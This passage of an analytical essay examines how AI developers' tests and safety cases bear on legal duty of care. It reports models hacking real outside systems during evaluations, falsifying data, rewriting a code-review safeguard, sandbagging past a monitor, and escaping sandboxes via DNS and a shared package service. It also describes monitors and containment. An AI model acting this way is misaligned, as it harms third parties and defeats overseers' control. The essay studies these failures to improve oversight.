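Small trials of this kind give imprecise results. Suppose 10 of 20 people complete the task with the model, and 6 of another 20 complete it without. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 50. This trial wouldn't support the company's claim that its model is harmless or prove a plaintiff's claim that it is dangerous. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points either way would take nearly 180 people in each group.

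OpenAI's High threshold in biology refers to uplift, meaning significant help for novices compared with the tools of 2021. For Astra, the company relied on earlier laboratory trials, outside testing and four sets of questions. On one set of 322 virology questions, the model got 56 per cent right, above the 31 per cent level of concern, which was based on how well experts do. Astra exceeded the level of concern on three of the four sets. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High and released it with the corresponding safeguards, while noting that further laboratory trials might change the assessment. That caveat seems right, because answering questions about a failed experiment is very different from helping a novice carry out an experiment successfully.

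### Attempts to defeat safeguards

Red teams look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to do what its developer has tried to block. OpenAI had four private firms attack Astra's safeguards and told them which layer had stopped each attempt, information ordinary users don't get. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked help that OpenAI's policies prohibit and left the model competent enough to provide it, and none of the firms found one.

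OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with developing attacks, and OpenAI then took measures against those jailbreaks. The search could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and one measured part of it used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a high-end AI chip. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that what a red team finds depends heavily on its access and budget. A court can't give much weight to a statement that a red team failed unless it knows both.

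SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, measured refusals directly. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. Astra's answers to the 17 per cent it should have refused but didn't weren't necessarily all dangerous, since SecureBio had noted that the earlier model's answers to such requests varied a lot in risk.

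Even a very high success rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88 per cent.

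OpenAI concedes that some broadly effective jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Red-team results can support a claim that jailbreaks are this hard to find, but not that the safeguards will hold against everyone.

### Tests of behaviour under temptation

The fourth design tests whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. The tester sets a very hard or impossible task and leaves a forbidden shortcut within reach. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a neighbouring system that was not part of the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately.

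OpenAI also published a less favourable result from AISI. The institute simulated hacking exercises in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by using fake identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. When the instructions included an explanation of the harm false data would cause, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

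OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, letting each model take the next turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A turn counted as seriously misaligned if a reasonable user would strongly object to it. In one flagged turn, Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live. The replay is the closest of all these tests to ordinary use, although another AI system had to imitate the software tools.

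OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and released it with a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The test results are better evidence of how the two models compare than of how often either one fails, because testers chose most of the scenarios for being difficult.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest p at which a clean record would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

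(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this to a model that people use ten million times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a company that cites 1,000 clean trials has not ruled out 30,000 failures a day. A small number of failures leaves similar uncertainty. AISI's 2 failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05 and 1.4 per cent.

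Testing alone cannot establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Buhl and colleagues give a sample threshold of a one in ten million chance per year. If a model is used ten million times a day and any use could cause the catastrophe, the allowed probability is about 3 in 10^17 per use. Establishing that by testing would take roughly 10^17 trials without a catastrophe. A developer has to rely on other arguments, such as what the model is unable to do or what else would have to go wrong.

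The formula also requires independent trials. If a tester runs one scenario 20,000 times, the tight bound applies only to that scenario. Apollo used six test environments for Astra. If a tester picked six scenarios at random and the model never failed in any of them, the upper bound on the share of other scenarios in which it would fail would be 39 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few scenarios.) Testers don't pick scenarios at random, so even that figure is unreliable.

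The bound applies only to the kinds of task tested, so it fails when the trials leave out something that happens in use. Suppose one real task in 10,000 is impossible as set and has a forbidden workaround, which the model uses 80 per cent of the time. Ten million uses a day would include 1,000 such tasks and produce 800 failures. If the test set contained no tasks of this kind, a million trials could produce no failures, and the formula would then give an upper bound of 30 failures a day.

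The 80 per cent in this example is realistic. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of simulations of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Before release, Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

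Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A court judging the company's care would be less concerned with this revision than with whether the people who approved the release had understood the point beforehand.

### Effort, recognition, leaks and late changes

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. OpenAI describes its results as lower bounds, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more. Refusals can also look like inability. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the 80 per cent threshold for concern. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. This probably overstates the model's ability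 somewhat, but someone who found a jailbreak might get answers to the questions it refused. A more direct solution is to test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

A model could also underperform deliberately. OpenAI told Astra to do so on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. Its framework requires testers in that situation to work around the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

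Models increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better when they do. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In the replay of staff tasks, OpenAI found signs of recognition in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs. When it repeated the comparison without the runs in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

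Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI pointed out that if Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they are simulated, its test results overstate the danger. The worst error is to mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude models did in the incidents described below.

An older problem is that test questions can leak into training data. ExploitBench uses published flaws, some of them public for years, and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 per cent, according to a table of OpenAI's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two versions are scored differently, so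 leaks don't account for the whole drop from Astra's 100 per cent on the original. A leak makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous abilities, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it could make a model look safer on a test of behaviour.

The model that a company releases may differ from the one it tested. Apollo, for instance, examined a near-final version of Astra. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is more troubling because the company tested two versions and still chose badly. It had trained only the first with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. Anthropic released the second, which staff found much more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. In June 2026, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar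 to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic was reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake and thought it had probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Anthropic can fairly reply that its tests were too imprecise to show a real difference in safety between the two versions. A plaintiff would answer that a careful company runs more trials before choosing, for convenience, the version that scored slightly worse.

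### Release decisions that tests changed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the Critical designation official on 1 September and describes further delays to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. At release, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

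According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they have to stop the process concerned.

The tests changed Astra's safeguards, the timing of its release and who could use its most dangerous abilities. They didn't stop the release, which came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had set the threshold, run most of the tests and itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, all while rewriting the framework. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably ask whether a partial pause met the framework's requirement to halt. The designation would also make it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen a serious cyberattack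 carried out with Astra's help.

A few weeks later, tests did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

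The cancellation is good evidence that test results can lead OpenAI to change its plans, even when that means giving up a product. If OpenAI releases another model with similar results and that model hurts someone, plaintiffs can compare the two decisions and ask what had changed since September 2026.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testing a model's hacking ability is itself risky, because the tester gives a capable model a target and usually turns off the safeguards that would protect the public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such tests. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as severe.

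All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the internet connection live. Anthropic gives this account of what followed.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. |
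| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. |

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. TechSpot quotes it calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". After studying them more closely, Anthropic also blamed the models. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and added signs that the systems were real. This made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and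 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of the simulated replications, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which in this case was true, so it's hard to know how worrying the 30 per cent is. In a September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the incidents.

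### What a tester owes to outsiders

The duty of care extends to people whose systems a test might foreseeably reach. They haven't agreed to the test and may never learn of it. Yet a victim could struggle to win compensation. A company that spends a week checking and rebuilding its servers may have suffered only financial loss, and the duty to avoid causing such loss is much narrower.

Several precautions would have taken little effort. The most obvious is to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting, and to cancel the test if the attempt succeeds. This check takes minutes, and skipping it risks letting an unrestrained hacking model onto the open internet, so the omission is hard to defend under Learned Hand's formula.

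Another precaution is to state in the prompt which systems the model may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this. In AISI's experiment with Astra, more explicit wording cut the rate of attacks on outsiders from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent. That was a different model in a simulation, so the numbers may not carry over. The remaining 0.4 per cent is also a good reason not to rely on wording alone.

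A person or an automated monitor should also watch test runs as they happen. The runs in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it searched its records later. But watching an AI system is harder than watching a barge like the *Anna C*. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, caught this behaviour reliably.

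The outside partner made the exercises, while Anthropic chose the partner and supplied models without their usual safeguards. Both could have checked the connection, and a court could find that both should have. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without those safeguards, which they must meet beforehand. Any company that makes the same mistake now will find it hard to call the result unforeseeable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026.

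A sealed test environment is less realistic than a live one, and a model may recognise it more easily. AISI simulated the whole outside world in its tests of Astra, and the model sometimes noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions. There may be good scientific reasons for a live test, but it exposes strangers to a model with its safeguards off, so reasonable care should at least require a person on duty who can cut the connection.

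## Safety cases in use, from oil rigs to AI companies

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked past a temporary cover and exploded. The fire pumps didn't start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers near the water intakes. Gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms then burst and fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for an order to evacuate.

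Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The operator, Occidental, used a written permit system through which the night shift should have learned about the missing valve. Cullen found that managers had too readily believed the system worked because nobody reported problems. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster without raising the alarm, and Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

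Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, and Britain made this compulsory in 1992. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, explain how it controls each hazard, and show that people could shelter and escape if the controls failed. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, must accept the document before the platform may operate. British nuclear operators had used safety cases since 1965, following a reactor fire at Windscale. Under this approach, as Habli and colleagues explain, the regulator sets goals and the company works out how to meet them, because it knows its own plant best. Britain has since extended the method to railways and, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, to high-rise housing.

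No British platform has had a comparable disaster since the rules took effect, but this is weaker evidence for safety cases than it sounds. If such disasters had previously happened once every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none between 1993 and 2026 would be about 27 per cent even if safety cases had no effect. Britain also made other changes after the fire, such as requiring emergency valves on the pipelines and moving offshore safety to a different regulator, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the safety cases.

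### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot duct. The layout of fuel pipes and ducts that allowed this had been part of the aircraft for decades.

BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the Ministry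 when it handed the work over.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. He therefore criticised how these organisations had used the method, but didn't recommend abandoning it. The aircraft's safety case documents nevertheless became evidence of carelessness, and an AI developer's could too.

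The assumption that 30 years of flying proved the aircraft safe was also statistically flawed. The crews' exposure to the danger depended on how the RAF used the Nimrod, and mid-air refuelling had become much more common than its designers expected. AI companies face the same problem over a shorter time when they connect a familiar model to new tools or let it work for longer without supervision.

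### Arguing that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design.

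Leveson compares this unfavourably with SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. SUBSAFE has strict requirements for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface, and inspectors demand objective evidence that each requirement has been met. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the half-century before SUBSAFE and has never lost one that the programme certified. That record is impressive, but it lacks a control group. Strict requirements are also easier to write for a hull than for a language model, because engineers know which parts of a hull keep the water out.

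Haddon-Cave proposed making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have since proposed that a developer's safety case should come with a risk case written by somebody else, whereas Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case.

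Another remedy is to require reviewers to write down the defeaters described earlier, which are reasons to doubt each claim. Their value depends on who writes them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date can list minor doubts and leave out the one that would delay the product. An outsider has less reason to do that, but may not know the system well enough to find the worst flaw.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt is sceptical of the whole format for frontier AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They call it "paper safety" when a document merely approves decisions that people have already made. Both sides object to writing the conclusion first, so they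 disagree less than they seem to.

Hardly any studies could settle whether safety cases reduce accidents. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) investigated the question for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, relying mainly on existing literature and practitioners' experience. Practitioners can explain how writing a safety case changed their decisions, but not how many accidents would have happened without it. A more practical experiment would test Leveson's objection directly by planting known flaws in a system, giving some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and counting how many flaws each group found.

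### Driverless cars

The best examples of AI safety cases tested in real use come from driverless cars. Companies have used safety cases for these cars for years, and the cars crash often enough for statisticians to compare them with human drivers.

Companies that tested early self-driving cars missed some hazards. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, which was meant as a safety measure but dragged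 her about 20 feet.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is meant to make omissions like these less likely. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case, gives long lists of things the company must consider, from unusual road users to maintenance errors, and asks for an independent assessment. It sets no minimum score for driving ability. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal after launch that a claim in the safety case was false. For instance, if the case assumes that the car almost always detects pedestrians, the company must keep counting how often it misses them.

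*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, tries to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company considers hazards from failing hardware and software, from the car's driving decisions, and from running the service, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic. It sets criteria for each before launch, predicts how the cars will perform, and checks the predictions against what happens on the road. Waymo has published this approach but not the complete safety case for its cars.

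Waymo has published much more about crashes than other companies have. In an analysis of its cars' first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's researchers found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. For crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 for Waymo and 4.7 for human drivers. By the end of September 2025, the cars had driven 127 million miles. Waymo reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and about 80 per cent fewer involving any injury.

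These comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo employees did most of the research. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human figures include old cars with worse brakes and fewer safety features, and until recently Waymo's passenger service mostly avoided motorways. Waymo's figures include crashes its cars didn't cause, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a light, but the human figures include such crashes too.

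A study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers the last two points. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two liability claims for bodily injury, counting both settled and open claims, while human drivers would be expected to have 26. The gap remained large when the researchers compared Waymo only with human drivers in newer cars. Insurance claims are a better measure of who was at fault, but two claims are a very small sample.

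A good average can also hide a specific danger. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Waymo recalled its software that December. These violations are consistent with the crash figures, since passing a bus rarely leads to a collision. But if a car had hit a child, a good record over 127 million miles would not have shown what Waymo did after the first few reports. Courts judge particular crashes, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly liable for a death involving its driver-assistance system.

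### Why driving alone cannot settle deaths

Injuries are common enough to measure quickly. Waymo's cars had about 4 injury crashes over their first 7.1 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Deaths are far rarer, and in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers.

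Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the fewest miles that would show a rate no worse than this, with 95 per cent confidence, are

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The same fleet would take about 400 years to drive the roughly 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent.

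A fleet needs more miles to show this if anyone dies, about 435 million with one death and about 580 million with two. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but the death counts in this comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who were not at fault. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would be weak evidence, since a fleet exactly as deadly as the average American driver would have a 25 per cent chance of getting that far without one. Waymo's cars have driven many more miles since September 2025, but they have also changed, and adding up all the miles assumes that the death rate of last year's software is a guide to this year's.

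Companies therefore need other evidence. Waymo's engineers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of the vehicles involved. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructions like these let companies use decades of human accidents without waiting for new ones. But they include only crashes that humans have, and no human driver would have dragged the woman in San Francisco in quite the way the Cruise car did.

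Self-driving cars have one advantage over frontier models, which is a well-defined setting. Waymo can limit its cars to certain streets and keep them off the road in a snowstorm. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), a doctoral student's account of his field, describes how safety engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings and then state the conditions in which it will operate. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they never address some of the risks they are responsible for. Long argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to highly capable AI, or whether they work at all, because anyone who tries first runs into unsolved scientific problems.

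### Releasing a system in stages

A company that can't prove safety in advance can begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

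Suppose the physician approves all 100 prescriptions without a correction. By the usual rule for trials with no errors, the error rate would be below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The table gives the chance of 100 approvals without a correction for several true error rates.

| True error rate | Chance of 100 cases without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
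| 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

The first stage is thus very good at catching a bad system but poor at telling a decent system from an excellent one. If the software made an error with one patient in 100, it would have a better than one-in-three chance of getting through the first stage without an error, and would then harm or fail 1,000 people in every 100,000.

The 100 patients may also not include anyone with an uncommon condition that affects treatment. If one patient in 50 has a condition that makes a particular cream unsuitable, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 100 has it. Some errors appear only later, when a patient has an allergic reaction or turns out to have had something other than acne. And the physician sees the AI's recommendation before deciding, which makes it easier to agree. In a stricter test, physicians would choose a treatment for some of the patients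 without seeing the software's choice.

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. After the 100th patient that protection ends, and an error is also less likely to be found. Suppose the service later handles 200 patients a week, the software gets two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. Each week's check has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the two mistakes. After ten weeks, there would be an 88 per cent chance that a physician had seen at least one mistake, but 20 patients would already have had the wrong treatment.

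This may be a reasonable trade-off for acne creams, since the list of permitted drugs limits the possible harm, but the same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy. A regulator can learn more from any such pilot by deciding, before seeing the results, how many corrections would stop it from moving to the next stage.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

AI companies used to see safety cases mainly as a condition of release. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model could harm outsiders before anyone proposed to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.) Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases,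 which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

The Chinese journalist 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the required contents fall under three headings. Under alignment, the developer must describe how it checks training data and repairs tasks that reward cheating. It must also track whether the model notices it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Under containment, the developer must explain what confines the model and how testers keep trying to break out. It must also store records of the model's activity in a form nobody can alter. Under monitoring, it must show that its alarms catch the known kinds of misbehaviour.

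Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. This is close to what Leveson wanted, because at least one person has the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. Its success will depend on whether that person gets enough time and can criticise a senior colleague's project without being punished for it later.

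The file then goes to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. An individual veto is an improvement on a majority vote because one worried person can stop the run. But everyone with a veto works for the company that stands to gain from the model, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade a regulator that gains nothing from the oil.

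Training should also pause automatically, without a veto, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants staff to run experiments to find the cause, notify affected outsiders quickly and publish the findings. The company should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, according to 凤凰网. That matters because companies use models to generate training data and score other models, so one model's faults can spread to its successors.

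OpenAI said it was still putting these recommendations into practice. They address one criticism by Feakins and colleagues, that AI safety cases began only when a model was ready for release. Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting a system's safety case by phase, because decisions in one phase create risks in the next. Keeping a file for each training run could split the case in this way unless someone also maintains the argument that connects the files.

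### A rule and its first test

OpenAI published the guidelines during a pause that one of its models had caused. On 20 September, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's reports.

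OpenAI had already announced a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or stopping the run in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This alert was correct, and staff seem to have missed the limit by about two hours, unless the rule did not yet apply to that run. The software worked well, and the delay came after a human had taken over. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers.

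OpenAI's November update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞 describes what OpenAI relies on at each stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
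| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

The order is sensible. OpenAI believes it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it confines models while it knows least about them. The second stage is probably the most dangerous transition, because a model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models, including the next one. A plaintiff hurt by something that happened at that stage would want to see the review for that stage rather than the later system card.

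OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The mechanism works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop button. But OpenAI says it once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and that many agents would do 97 hours of combined work before the order took effect. Faster decisions would now help far more than a faster cutoff, because if people first spent two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order, as they did in September, the agents would do 25,000 hours of work.

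The July break-in illustrates why the barriers also have to be independent. According to 日本時事新聞, the company had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through this service, so both kinds of isolation failed through one tool. In Long's terms, OpenAI had probably drawn its boundary too tightly, around the sandboxes but not the services connected to them.

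If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If a service they share lets a model past both once in 10,000 attempts, the combined risk is about 100 times higher, even if each barrier does well when tested separately. A safety case for a training run should therefore list everything the barriers have in common.

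### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind do

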